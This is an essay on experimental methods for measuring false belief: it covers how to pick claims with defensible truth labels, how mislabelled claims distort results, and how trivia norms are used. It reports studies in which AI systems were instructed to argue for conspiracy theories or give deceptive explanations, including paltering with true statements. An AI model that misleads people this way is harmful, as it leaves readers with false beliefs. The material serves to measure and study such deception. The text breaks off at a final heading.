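# Choosing claims with known truth values to measure false belief

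## What a false-belief measure needs from its claims

Researchers who study how texts mislead people usually ask participants how far they accept a statement, called the *target claim*, then give them something persuasive to read or discuss, and then ask again. The persuasive material may be a short story, a news item, an essay or, in much recent work, a conversation with a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Experimenters have used trivia, invented events, established scientific findings and current political disputes as target claims, and some of these are much better suited to measuring false belief than others.

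The choice of claims matters for judging AI-generated text because persuasion and deception can produce the same measured shift in belief. When an AI system moves its readers ten points towards a claim, it has informed them if the claim is true and misled them if it is false.

### The basic experiment

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied belief in conspiracy theories using a design with all the usual parts. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why. A language model condensed the description into a single statement, and the participant rated it on a scale from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). This rating is the *starting belief*. An AI system then argued against the theory in a conversation with the participant, who afterwards rated the same statement again. The *belief shift* is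 the second rating minus the first. This experiment tried to talk people out of a belief, but an experiment on misleading them can run the same way with the AI's instructions reversed. In many other experiments, the claim comes from the experimenter's fixed list rather than from the participant.

A control group went through the same steps but chatted with the AI about something else, either firefighters, experiences with American medical care, or cats and dogs as companions. This group was needed because ratings change even without persuasion. The analysis kept only people who had rated their theory at 50 or higher, and some of them will have given a higher number than they would have on another day. Their next rating will tend to fall whatever happens in between, an effect called regression to the mean. The control group's ratings should fall for the same reason, so the experimenter can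 subtract that fall from the change in the persuaded group.

Random assignment makes it fair to compare the two groups' final ratings without a first rating, but people's starting points differ so much that the result is noisy. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites a calculation that an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation requires about 1,000 participants if researchers ask only at the end, and between 200 and 600 if they ask twice, depending on how closely a person's two ratings agree. Researchers have traditionally worried that the first question alerts people to the study's purpose or ties them to their first answer. Jordan and colleagues did find that asking twice weakens measured effects a little, but they still recommend it for most purposes.

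### The false-belief shift

To turn a belief shift into a measure of being misled, the experimenter needs a *truth label*, a record of whether the target claim is true or false. The *false-belief shift* is then the movement away from the truth in the persuaded group, net of the change in the control group. Write P₁ and P₂ for the persuaded group's average rating before and after, C₁ and C₂ for the control group's, and let s be +1 when the claim is false and −1 when it is true:

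false-belief shift = s × [(P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)]

The part in square brackets is a difference of differences. The sign in front makes a positive result mean "further from the truth" for both sorts of claim. Suppose an AI system argues for one false claim and against one true claim, with these invented results:

| Claim and direction of argument | Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
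| False claim, AI argues for it | Persuaded | 40 | 58 | +18 |
| | Control | 41 | 44 | +3 |
| True claim, AI argues against it | Persuaded | 72 | 60 | −12 |
| | Control | 71 | 69 | −2 |

For the false claim, the false-belief shift is 18 − 3 = 15 points. For the true claim, the bracket is −12 − (−2) = −10, and the sign turns this into a false-belief shift of 10 points. The AI misled people both times. Averaging the raw changes in the persuaded groups (+18 and −12) would give +3, which might suggest that almost nothing had happened. If the experimenter had wrongly labelled the first claim as true, its 15 points of deception would enter the results as 15 points of correction.

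The same arithmetic yields the *truth advantage*, the amount by which persuasion towards true claims exceeds persuasion towards false ones. Arguing against a false claim is persuasion towards the truth, so one false claim and two groups of participants are enough for a simple version. If a second AI argues against the false claim in the table and its participants go from 40 to 23, that is a change of −17, or −20 after subtracting the control group's rise of 3. The truth advantage is then 20 − 15 = 5 points. Without the control group, it would appear to be 17 − 18 = −1. The control group's drift of three points shifts the comparison by six because it adds to one effect and subtracts from the other.

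In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for a conspiracy theory with some participants and against it with others. They left out a control group because earlier work with the design had found essentially no change in one. Drift common to both groups doesn't affect the total gap between them. It does distort a comparison of how much belief rose in one group with how much it fell in the other, so that comparison is reliable only to the extent that drift is near zero. They recruited people who were uncertain about the theory they discussed, which makes regression to the mean less of a threat than it is among confirmed believers.

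A quiz can also measure false belief, using percentages of correct answers instead of ratings. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants questions with two possible answers while a persuader argued for the right or the wrong one. A control group took the quiz alone. The drop in correct answers relative to the control group replaces the false-belief shift. Because each question has only two answers, a persuader who argues for the wrong one argues both for a false claim and against a true one.

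### Attitudes, beliefs and the accuracy of the text

Only a change in what people believe can be a false-belief shift. It is easy to confuse this with a change in what they favour, or with the number of falsehoods the AI produced.

Foreign aid illustrates the difference between an attitude and a belief. One of the older experiments that Jordan and colleagues repeated tells some participants that foreign aid makes up about 1 percent of the US federal budget, and then measures support for spending on it. A participant can be wrong about the budget share, but support for the spending has no truth value. If an essay increases support for foreign aid, that change alone doesn't show whether the essay used honest means. An attitude also can't substitute for a measure of the related belief. Nyhan (2021), in *Facts and Myths about Misperceptions*, describes experiments from the 2016 US election in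 which a fact-check made people's beliefs about crime more accurate but had no measurable effect on their support for a candidate. Ratings of the argument itself are even less direct evidence of belief, since a reader can call an argument strong without changing their mind. Liu and colleagues chose questions with checkable answers partly to avoid relying on how people feel about an AI's argument.

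The accuracy of a text doesn't determine whether its readers end up with accurate beliefs. Suppose an AI is trying to convince people that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. It could truthfully point out that more of the world's land drains into the Atlantic than into any other ocean, and a reader could easily draw the false conclusion from that. Conversely, an AI that cites a made-up study in support of a true claim has produced a falsehood, but its readers may end up closer to the truth. For this reason Costello and colleagues, in their work on promoting conspiracies, scored the AI's individual statements for accuracy and separately checked the conspiracy theories that participants had named. They use the term *paltering* for misleading people with true statements, which a count of the AI's errors would miss.

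### What a target claim must supply

A false-belief measure first needs claims whose truth labels the experimenter can defend, which rules out opinions. The materials for *That's just like, your opinion, man*, an experiment on repetition and belief, include three versions of one statement: that William Cullen invented the refrigerator in 1748 (labelled true), that Thomas Paine invented it in 1898 (labelled false), and that the refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s. A participant can agree or disagree with the third, but historical evidence couldn't show that they were mistaken.

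Researchers use different standards for calling a claim false. *The news we use* (Webster, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of claims that people have called false. One is the story that a Muslim asylum seeker carried out the 2024 stabbings in Southport, England, which public facts about the attacker refute. Another is the denial of human-caused climate change, which contradicts an overwhelming scientific consensus. The third is that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, for which the evidence remains inconclusive. Nyhan's definition of a misperception includes both claims that "can be shown to be false" and claims that lack convincing and systematic evidence. This wider definition can cover claims about hidden plots, which nobody can directly disprove, but it leaves more to the researcher's judgement. A *label error* is a truth label that is wrong, out of date or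 impossible to decide from the claim's wording.

Many such errors start with the wording. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticize journalists who check politicians' statements for treating a sentence with several facts in it as a single fact, and for grading predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the event. Experimenters can make both mistakes. Even the Cullen sentence contains a name and a date, and a participant who accepts the name but doubts the date has no good number to give. "Invented" is also slightly ambiguous, since it could mean the first demonstration of artificial cooling or the first machine that anyone could use. A target claim should have only one reading, shared by the experimenter and the participant.

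Initial belief in a claim must also leave room for change, because someone who already rates a false claim at 95 out of 100 can raise that rating by only five points. Experimenters find suitable claims with a *norming study*, a preliminary survey of how many people know or believe each candidate. In the norming study for *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, an experiment on fact-checks, 91 people rated 48 claims from 1 to 5 for familiarity and believability. The researchers dropped every claim that scored above 2 for familiarity, or below 2 or above 4 for believability. They then picked six true and six false claims from the remaining 22.

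The set needs true claims as much as false ones. Webster and colleagues point out that if participants see only false news, an apparent improvement in spotting it may just be a general rise in suspicion. A text that made readers doubt everything would look protective in such a study, even though it would also make them lose true beliefs.

The claims also need *realism*. They should closely resemble, in familiarity, stakes and available evidence, the claims that mislead people outside the laboratory. Formatting a claim as a social-media post does not make it realistic, since it may still be one that no one cares about. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* makes the stricter recommendation that researchers define the population of information they are studying and then draw items from it, at random if possible. A researcher who picks a dozen striking falsehoods by hand has not defined a population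 to which the results could generalise.

Researchers also need truth labels for proper *debriefing*, in which they tell participants after the last rating what was false and why. An experiment that succeeds in misleading people leaves them with false beliefs, which researchers have a duty to correct.

### Four kinds of claim and a trade-off

General-knowledge trivia supplies claims such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Anyone with an atlas can confirm that this is false, and few people have a reason to argue about it.

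Experimenters can invent both a claim and the facts that make it true or false. A story might report that a warehouse fire in a fictional town began with a faulty heater. Participants cannot have heard of the fire before, and the experimenter decides what caused it, so the claim's truth value is as certain as possible. The drawback is that participants bring no prior evidence or loyalties to the question.

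Settled scientific claims, such as the claim that human activity is warming the climate, have a long record of research behind them. Disproved conspiracy theories, such as the theory that the trails behind aircraft are chemicals for controlling people's behaviour, belong in the same group for this purpose. People hold real views on these matters and sometimes act on them. But labelling these claims true or false depends on expert evidence that neither the participant nor, usually, the experimenter has examined first-hand.

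Contested political claims, such as "raising the minimum wage reduces employment", are closest to what worries people about mass persuasion. Economists disagree about this claim, and the answer may depend on the size of the rise, the place and the period, so the claim has no single reading and can't be confidently labelled true or false.

Along this range, certainty mostly falls as realism rises, and not just because of how researchers pick their items. People keep arguing over a claim partly because the evidence is unclear to them, and often it is unclear to the experimenter too. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) make a stronger claim in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*. They argue that if a claim were unambiguously false, everyone would see that it was false and no one would believe it. If so, a researcher who insisted on perfect certainty would have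 no false beliefs to study.

People can hold false beliefs about a claim whose truth value is certain, because the experimenter may have evidence that participants lack or do not want. The size of the oceans is beyond dispute, for example, but people without an atlas in front of them still get it wrong. Nyhan gives several reasons why politics produces misperceptions, including missing evidence, strong preferences between parties, and little incentive to be accurate. His example of the claim that vaccines cause autism has believers and serious consequences, and research leaves little doubt that it is false. Claims with more certain truth values tend to be less realistic, but some offer a good deal of both certainty and realism.

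Whether a claim's truth value is known can also change over time. *Broadening Misinformation Research* introduces the term "evidence retrievability" for a property that a claim has at a given date, since the evidence available then may be partial or open to dispute. The origin of COVID-19 matters a great deal to many people, and claims about it may one day be firmly labelled true or false. Until then, an experimenter who shifts belief in a laboratory leak by ten points has measured persuasion, but can't tell whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

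## How certain a truth label must be

Few sets of claims are labelled without mistakes, so an experimenter needs to know how much a few wrong truth labels can distort the results. The effect depends on what the experiment measures, since the same mislabelled claims can shrink a truth advantage and inflate a false-belief shift.

### What wrong labels do to a result

Suppose an AI system argues for every claim in a set, and the experimenter has labelled some of the claims true and the others false. On average the AI moves people T points towards claims that really are true and F points towards claims that really are false, so the real truth advantage is T − F. Let e be the share of the claims labelled false that are really true, and f the share of the claims labelled true that are really false. Each group is then a mixture, with these averages:

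claims labelled true: (1 − f)T + fF

claims labelled false: eT + (1 − e)F

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured truth advantage = (1 − e − f) × (T − F)

An experiment might use 28 claims, 14 with each label, with T at 20 points and F at 10. If two labels in each group are wrong, e and f are both 1/7. The claims labelled true then average (12 × 20 + 2 × 10) ÷ 14 = 18.6 points, and the claims labelled false average 11.4. The measured advantage is about 7.1 points, but the real one is 10. With only one wrong label among the 28, the measured advantage would be 9.3. It disappears if e and f add up to 1, and changes sign if they add up to more than 1.

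A smaller effect also takes more data to detect. The amount required grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect five-sevenths of the original size needs about twice as much data for the same chance of detection. An experimenter who knows e and f can recover the 10 points by dividing the measured advantage by (1 − e − f), but the margin of error grows by the same factor, so the correction doesn't restore the lost precision.

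Wrong labels have the opposite effect in a study that uses only the claims labelled false and measures how far the AI misled people. In the same example, the measured false-belief shift is 11.4 points. But two of the 14 claims were true, and on those the AI moved people 20 points towards the truth. The average movement away from the truth was therefore (12 × 10 − 2 × 20) ÷ 14 = 5.7 points, half the measured figure.

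All of this assumes that persuasion depends only on a claim's real truth value, which is often doubtful. Experimenters tend to mislabel a false claim as true when the evidence for it looks good, and a persuader can use the same evidence on participants. Suppose the two false claims labelled true move people by 20 points, as correctly labelled true claims do, and the two true claims labelled false move them by only 10, as correctly labelled false claims do. The measured truth advantage is now 10 points. Sorting the claims by their real truth values gives averages of 18.6 and 11.4, so the real advantage is about 7.1 points. The wrong labels exaggerate the advantage here, and the experiment has measured how much easier it is to argue for claims that look true.

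A label can also change how the persuader behaves. Liu and colleagues gave their persuaders the answer to each trivia question and told them to argue for or against it. If that answer was wrong, a persuader told to help would sincerely argue for a falsehood, and one told to deceive would argue for the truth while believing it was false. The formula is most reliable for labeling errors that are unrelated to a claim's content and that neither the persuader nor the participant sees, such as a typo in the analysis file.

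### Claims that are only probably false

Sometimes a label is uncertain rather than wrong. Let q be the probability, on the best evidence available, that a claim is true, and write a participant's belief as a number b between 0 and 1 (the rating divided by 100). If the claim is true, the participant's error is 1 − b, and if it is false the error is b. Squaring each error and weighting it by its probability gives

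expected squared error = q(1 − b)² + (1 − q)b² = b² − 2qb + q

When persuasion moves the belief from b to b′, the expected squared error changes by

b′² − b² − 2q(b′ − b) = (b′ − b)(b′ + b − 2q)

A positive result means the shift is harmful in expectation. The first bracket is positive for an upward shift, so an upward shift is harmful in expectation only if q is below the midpoint of b and b′.

| Belief before | Belief after | Midpoint | Probability that the claim is true (q) | Change in expected squared error | Result |
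|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.02 | +0.168 | Harm |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.020 | Improvement |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Neither |

The beliefs in the top row are close to those in Costello and colleagues' first experiment on promoting conspiracies, where participants started at about 55 out of 100 and rose by about 14 points when the AI argued for the theory. In the middle row, a sceptic comes to see an unlikely claim as slightly more likely. An experimenter who had simply labelled that claim false would record a false-belief shift of 10 points, although the sceptic has moved closer to what the evidence supports. In the bottom row, someone who leaned slightly one way now leans equally slightly the other way.

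A truth label must be much more certain when participants already reject the claim than when they are undecided. Moving people from 0.55 to 0.69 is harmful in expectation for any q below 0.62, so an experimenter can be quite unsure about the claim and still be right about the direction of the effect. The size of the expected harm is more sensitive to q, falling from 0.168 to 0.034 as q rises from 0.02 to 0.50. For the sceptics who start at 0.05, a ten-point rise is harmful in expectation only if the claim has less than a 10 percent chance of being true.

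Error can also be measured as expected absolute error, q(1 − b) + (1 − q)b. This changes by (b′ − b)(1 − 2q), so lowering belief in any claim with a q below one half always reduces it, as if the claim were plainly false. By that measure the sceptic in the middle row got worse, and the ideal belief in a claim with a 20 percent chance of being true would be zero. The ordinary false-belief shift has the same limitation. The limitation matters little when q is very close to 0 or 1, but squared error is better for uncertain claims because people minimise it by believing a claim as strongly as the evidence warrants.

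The formula applies to individual participants, and using group averages in it can give the wrong answer. Suppose q is 0.20, one person's belief moves from 0.05 to 0.25, and another's stays at 0.55. The first person's expected error falls by 0.02 and the second's doesn't change, so the average expected error falls by 0.01. But their average belief rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and using those two averages in the formula gives a harm of 0.03. Ratings also aren't always probabilities. Someone who chooses 50 on a scale may be giving even odds or may have no idea.

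If each of 14 claims labelled false has a one-in-seven chance of being true, the experimenter can be 86 percent sure of any one label but should expect two of them to be wrong. If the claims labelled true are equally doubtful, the experiment loses nearly 30 percent of its truth advantage.

### Errors in published sets of claims

Published experiments contain such mistakes, sometimes even when the researchers chose their labels carefully. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked participants to rate trivia statements or news headlines before and after an AI system called them true or false. Some participants also saw an explanation. The researchers called the AI's feedback "honest" if its verdict was right and "deceptive" if it was wrong.

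One of their trivia statements was "The black box in a plane is black". A figure that illustrates the materials labels this statement true, and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. The full list of statements in the supplement labels the statement false and the explanation honest. Flight recorders are orange, so the figure is wrong. The mistake may well be confined to the illustration, and nothing in the paper indicates that it affected the results.

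The list also contains errors. It labels the statement "Bugatti cars are made in Italy" as false, but the explanation marked honest begins with TRUE and then describes Bugatti as a French manufacturer. The explanation marked deceptive begins with FALSE and then places the company's first factory in Turin. The two verdicts seem to have been swapped. If participants saw the item as printed, the supposedly honest AI gave them the wrong answer. Another statement, that the radius bone is in the leg, has the correct label, but its honest explanation puts the femur, which is the thigh bone, at the lower end of the leg. "Honest" in this experiment describes the verdict, so an explanation marked honest can still give a wrong reason.

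Danry and colleagues had a sensible method for checking the explanations. A professional fact-checker instructed them, each independently judged whether every explanation was true, and then they compared answers. The black-box and Bugatti errors look more like mistakes in record-keeping than in research. A correct judgement can become a wrong label when someone copies it into a figure or table, so somebody needs to compare the final list with what participants saw.

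Liu and colleagues print all their questions in an appendix, so readers can inspect them in the same way. One statement, labelled true, is that Hancock is the last name of the first "singer" of the Declaration of Independence, presumably a misprint for "signer". If the misprint occurs only in the appendix, it did not affect the results. If participants saw it, some will have read it as "signer" while others judged a claim about singing, and no single label fits both readings.

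A more serious problem affects a claim from their second experiment, which the appendix labels true, that over 100 million Americans received doses of polio vaccine in the 1950s and 1960s containing a virus that might cause cancer. An official figure for everyone vaccinated while some of the supply was contaminated wouldn't be enough to support the label, because the number who received contaminated doses could be far smaller. The round number adds to the risk, since a best estimate of 95 million would make the claim false even if the history behind it was almost exactly as described. The claim was also one of only six labeled true among the 12 on conspiracies. If only this label were wrong, f would be 1/6 for that group, and the measured truth advantage would be five-sixths of the real one.

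Many news headlines are ambiguous in a different way, because they report what somebody said. Danry and colleagues used a headline, labelled true, in which a whistle-blower alleges that armed Mexicans were smuggled in to guard the border wall. The headline is true as a report if a whistle-blower made the allegation. A participant who rates it low may accept that the whistle-blower said this but doubt that the smuggling happened, and the experimenter would count the low rating as an error.

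Wrong labels can also do harm after the last rating. In their debriefing, Liu and colleagues told participants the correct answers to all the questions except the forecasts. If a label in such a list is wrong, the experimenter gives participants false information as a correction.

### Facts that expire and forecasts

Some correct labels become wrong within a few months. Liu and colleagues included a question about which landlocked European country Daniel Risch "is" the prime minister of, with Liechtenstein as the correct answer. That answer is correct only while he holds the office. They ran their first experiment on 10 February 2025, but the paper gives no date for the second, which used the same pool of questions, so readers can't check whether the label was still correct then. Another question in the pool avoids this problem because it is about official languages "as of January 2023".

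Liechtenstein would remain the better answer to the Risch question even after a change of government, because the only other option was Bozenschloss, an invented country. If the same fact were presented as a true-or-false statement, a change of government could make its label wrong.

Outdated labels are harder to notice on claims about recent periods. The financial questions in the second experiment include statements about how investments performed "over the past 10 years" or "over the past 20 years". These periods move forward every day, so a later researcher could read the same sentence without realizing that the old label covers a different period. Other claims can change from true to false but not back. Danry and colleagues' list labels as false a statement that the singer Ariana Grande is 25 or under, and that label will stay correct because people only get older.

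The truth value of a forecast becomes known only after the experiment. Liu and colleagues asked participants 18 questions about the near future, such as whether a stock index would close higher two weeks later or whether Mike Johnson would still be Speaker of the House. They collected data on recent trends on 27 January, ran the experiment on 10 February and recorded the outcomes on 24 February. Forecasts have the advantage that participants can't look up the answers.

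They also used three meanings of "correct" in the same experiment. They told the AI persuader to treat as correct whichever answer it thought most likely, given the recent trend. They counted participants as complying with a truthful push if they chose the answer that continued the trend. They measured accuracy against the answer that turned out to be right. The trend continued in 14 of the 18 cases. In the other four, a push towards the trend favoured the wrong answer, and the matching "deceptive" push favoured the right one.

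By the first formula, a label error of 4/18 in each direction gives a multiplier of 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56, so a real truth advantage of 10 points on these questions would appear as 5.6. When Liu and colleagues left the forecasts out, the benefit of the AI's truthful persuasion and the harm of its deceptive persuasion both grew by a few points. Label errors in the forecasts would produce that pattern, although forecasts also differ from trivia in other ways.

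It is also debatable whether a persuader has misled anyone by arguing for a likely outcome that then fails to happen. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening and a persuader moves someone's estimate from 0.40 to 0.60. The person's squared error falls by 0.20 if the event happens and rises by 0.20 if it doesn't. Scoring by the outcome credits or blames the persuader for luck, whereas the second formula gives an expected change of zero. Luck averages out over hundreds of forecasts but not over 18. Experimenters who use forecasts would benefit from recording a probability for each one on the day of the experiment, for example from a panel of forecasters, and reporting results against both the probability and the outcome.

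### AI fact-checkers as a source of labels

Human checkers can assess a list of 28 claims in a few days, but they can't keep up when each participant brings a different claim or when the researcher wants to check everything an AI said. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 466,769 checkable claims to assess from more than 91,000 conversations, and used both language models and professional fact-checkers. At five minutes a claim, one person would need about 39,000 hours to check them all.

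Costello and colleagues used Sonar Pro, a Perplexity model that searches the live web, to score the accuracy of each participant's conspiracy theory from 0 to 100. They counted scores below 40 as false and scores of 60 or more as true, which made 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true. If these verdicts are right, they are good enough for comparing average effects. Because the AI argued both for and against the same kinds of theory, the 2 percent share of true theories counts twice in the formula, and a 10-point truth advantage would appear as 9.6. Even if half of the theories with middling scores were also true, it would appear as about 8.9.

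It is harder to establish how often the verdicts are right. Costello and colleagues rely on earlier work in which the model's verdicts tracked those of professional fact-checkers. They also report 84 percent agreement between AI and human judges on whether an AI had tried to persuade someone, and 87 percent agreement on whether a participant's social-media post argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Those figures can't be used to estimate the accuracy of the verdicts, because neither task involves deciding whether a claim is true.

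Raw percentage agreement is a poor guide when nearly all the claims are false. If a human and an AI each picked 91 percent of the theories at random and called them false, they would still agree about 84 percent of the time (0.91² + 0.09² = 0.836). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In this example, kappa would be about 0. The 87 percent agreement on the social-media posts corresponds to a kappa of 0.62.

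The two error rates e and f are more useful for correcting results than any overall figure. To estimate them, people who can't see the AI's verdicts need to check one sample of the claims it called false and another of those it called true. The samples need to be separate because a simple random sample of 100 of these conspiracy theories would include only about two that the AI called true. Sample size also matters, because if checkers find no errors in 100 claims, the real error rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

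A researcher also can't assume that the AI's score divided by 100 equals q. An accuracy score of 50 might mean that a claim is half right, or that nobody can settle it. Scores work as probabilities only if, for example, about 20 percent of the claims that score 20 are true, and a researcher has to check this using claims whose answers are known.

A more basic worry is circularity. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, one AI model did the persuading, another picked out its factual statements, and a third judged them. An AI also wrote the one-sentence version of each theory that participants rated. In a small fraction of cases, that sentence described the official account instead of the conspiracy, so a higher rating meant less belief in the theory. The researchers noticed and reversed those ratings, because otherwise some successful persuasion would have counted as failure.

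Language models learn from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. If a persuader and a fact-checker both accept a false claim, the persuader may argue for it with more confidence and better-looking evidence, and the fact-checker will then count the people it persuades as having learned something true. These non-random errors can exaggerate a truth advantage. The problem is worst when researchers want to know whether an AI told to be accurate misleads people less. If the same model, or a close relative, decides what is accurate, the experiment may measure only agreement between the persuader and the fact-checker.

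Costello and colleagues reduced the risk by using a fact-checker from a different company with access to the web. Liu and colleagues used a more circular secondary check, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified its own attempts at persuasion on the forecasting questions as truthful or deceptive. The results hardly changed, but a model from another developer or a human coder would have made the check more convincing. Comparing several AI fact-checkers only partly solves the problem, because they can all make the same mistake. Human checkers should therefore review some of the claims the models agree on, as well as those they disagree on.

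### A procedure for checking labels

Where the experimenter chooses the claims, people can check every one of them before the experiment begins. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Find two independent sources for the label. At least one should be the original record, such as a regulation, an official register or the published data. Two quiz websites that copied the same list count as one source. If two sources each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only about once in 400 times.
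2. Write down the date on which the label was true, and check it again on the day the experiment starts. If the fact can change, put the date into the claim itself.
3. Give the claim to several people who haven't seen the label, and ask them what would make it true and what would make it false. If they describe different things, rewrite the claim.
4. Apply a rule for exclusion, fixed before anyone has seen the results. The rule might remove any claim on which the sources conflict or the test readers still disagree, and any claim to which the checkers give a probability between 5 and 95 percent.
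5. Compare the final list of labels with the materials on participants' screens and with the file used for the analysis.

The reading test would catch problems that fact-checking could not. Liu and colleagues' trivia includes the statement that Ederle is the last name of the first man to swim the English Channel. The label "false" is correct because Gertrude Ederle was the first woman to do it. But a participant who knows about Ederle and reads too quickly to notice the word "man" will answer "true", and the experimenter will record the misreading as a false belief.

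Many doubtful claims need only a small change in wording.

| Claim as printed | Problem | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Risch is the prime minister of Liechtenstein (adapted from the two-option question) | The answer changes with the holder of the office | "On 10 February 2025, the prime minister of Liechtenstein was Daniel Risch" |
| More than 100 million Americans received a contaminated polio vaccine | Easy to confuse with the number vaccinated, and depends on a precise total | "Some of the polio vaccine that Americans received in the 1950s was contaminated with a virus" |
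| Over the past 20 years, an index fund has outperformed the average managed fund | The period moves with the calendar | Name the first and last years |
| A whistle-blower says that armed Mexicans were smuggled in to guard the border wall | Reports an allegation and an event | Ask about the allegation and the event separately |

Each repaired claim still needs its own sources, and the repair can make it less interesting. The polio claim, for example, loses its startling number, which may be much of why people repeat it.

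The exclusion rule is the most important step because it determines how much realism the experimenter gives up for certainty. A limit of 5 percent suits participants who start out sceptical, because even a small rise in their belief could be an improvement if the claim had a fair chance of being true. With undecided participants, the experimenter could use a looser limit and still identify the direction of harm correctly. An experimenter can keep an important but uncertain claim in the experiment by leaving it out of the truth advantage and reporting the change in expected squared error for a range of values of q. If a claim moves people from 0.40 to 0.60, the expected error rises by 0.08 for readers who think the claim has a 30 percent chance of being true and falls by 0.08 for those who think it has a 70 percent chance.

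## General-knowledge trivia

Trivia became a standard outcome measure for experiments on misleading texts because memory researchers already had hundreds of questions with short, checkable answers and knew roughly how many people could answer each one. Danry et al. and Liu et al. later used trivia to test AI persuaders, but most of the evidence comes from experiments with short stories.

### The published norms

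In 1980 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published norms for 300 questions on many subjects. Each question, such as "What is the name of the Lone Ranger's Indian sidekick?", asks for a single name or word, so an experimenter can mark the answers quickly and with few disputes. For each question, they reported what share of people recalled the answer and how long recall took. They also reported "feeling of knowing" ratings, in which people who can't recall an answer estimate how likely they are to recognise it.

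These figures go out of date even when the answers stay the same. *General knowledge norms* (Tauber, Dunlosky and colleagues, 2013) updated them after 32 years. In 1980, 87 percent of people could name Tonto as the Lone Ranger's sidekick, but few could in 2012. Only 7 percent knew in 1980 that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but two later wars there made that question easier. The new survey covered 671 American college students, according to Kent State University's *Kent State Research Shows Surprising Shifts in U.S. Knowledge*. Three or four of the questions stumped almost everyone in 1980, and about a quarter of the questions did by 2012.

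Tauber and colleagues added people's confidence in their answers, their guesses about how many of their peers would know, and a detailed list of their wrong answers. The wrong answers are particularly useful for choosing false claims. Discover's *How USA General Knowledge Has Changed, 1980* reports that about 30 percent of people placed Baghdad in Afghanistan and 7 percent called the fat on a whale "flubber". "Baghdad is the capital of Afghanistan" is therefore a falsehood that some people already find plausible without any persuasion. An experimenter would learn very little from a text that failed to convince anyone of an implausible falsehood, such as "Baghdad is the capital of Portugal".

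A change in the norms doesn't always mean that people have forgotten something. Discover reports that the question about the largest desert on Earth fell from 50th to 249th in a ranking by how many people answer each question correctly. The answer is Antarctica, but many people would say the Sahara, the largest hot desert, so a stricter answer key could produce the same fall as a loss of knowledge. Anyone who reuses an old norm needs to check which answer was counted as correct.

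Norms also describe only the population that was tested. Spanish and Russian researchers have produced their own, since a translated question about the Lone Ranger would measure familiarity with American television. Norms from American students may likewise be a poor guide for choosing questions for adults recruited online.

Question difficulty determines what an experiment can find. Easy questions test whether a text can override knowledge that most participants have. With harder questions, the text mostly supplies an answer to people who had none. On very obscure questions, almost everyone starts without an answer, so the text's effect is easy to see, but participants have no prior knowledge to help them resist it. Mixing difficulties works only if the experimenter reports the results for each level separately, because a single average doesn't show whether the text mostly changed existing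 beliefs or supplied missing answers.

Even an accurate norm describes a group, so it can't identify which participants know a fact. If 80 percent of people know it, one participant in five probably doesn't. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Brashier, Fazio and colleagues therefore used the norms and also quizzed each participant after the main task. They were studying the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable if you have seen it before. Repetition made false statements more believable even to participants who knew better. The researchers call this failure to use stored knowledge "knowledge neglect".

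### Planting errors in stories

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had participants read short stories that mentioned facts about the real world. After a short delay, the participants took a general-knowledge test.

The method uses three versions of the same sentence. In the correct version, a character might say that he wants to cross "the Pacific, the world's largest ocean". In the misleading version, he wants to cross "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean", and in the neutral version, just "the world's largest ocean". All participants later answer a question about which ocean is the largest. Those who read the neutral version serve as the control group for that fact. Each participant reads some facts in each version, so the same person can be in the control group for one fact and the misled group for another.

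Experimenters rotate the versions so that each fact appears equally often in every version across participants. Otherwise, the facts in the misleading condition might be harder than those in the neutral one. Contested claims can rarely be changed from one version to another by swapping a single word.

An experiment published in 2022 used two of Marsh's stories and 24 facts from the 1980 norms. Seventy-two undergraduates read both stories, spent five minutes on an unrelated puzzle after each, and answered open questions, which they were told to leave blank rather than guess. The results by condition were as follows.

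| Reference in the story | Correct answer | The story's false answer | Blank or another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51.4% | 3.5% | 45.1% |
| Neutral | 30.6% | 4.6% | 64.8% |
| Misleading | 21.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% |

A misleading reference in a story raised the share of people giving the false answer by 31.9 percentage points over the neutral version. Correct answers fell by 9.4 points. The other 22.5 points came from people who would otherwise have left a blank or made a different mistake. An experimenter who counted only the lost correct answers would therefore find less than a third of the effect. Counting only the story's false answer wouldn't show how many of the people who gave it would otherwise have answered correctly.

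The table also implies a truth advantage of roughly −11 points, because correct references raised correct answers by 20.8 points while misleading references raised false answers by 31.9. Most of this apparent advantage for falsehood comes from the difference in starting points. Without help, almost a third of participants could already give the right answer, whereas hardly anyone gave the false one. Correct references moved 30 percent of the answers that were not already right to the right answer (20.8 out of 69.4), and misleading references moved 33 percent of the answers that were not already false in this way to the false one (31.9 out of 95.4).

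### Errors about things people know

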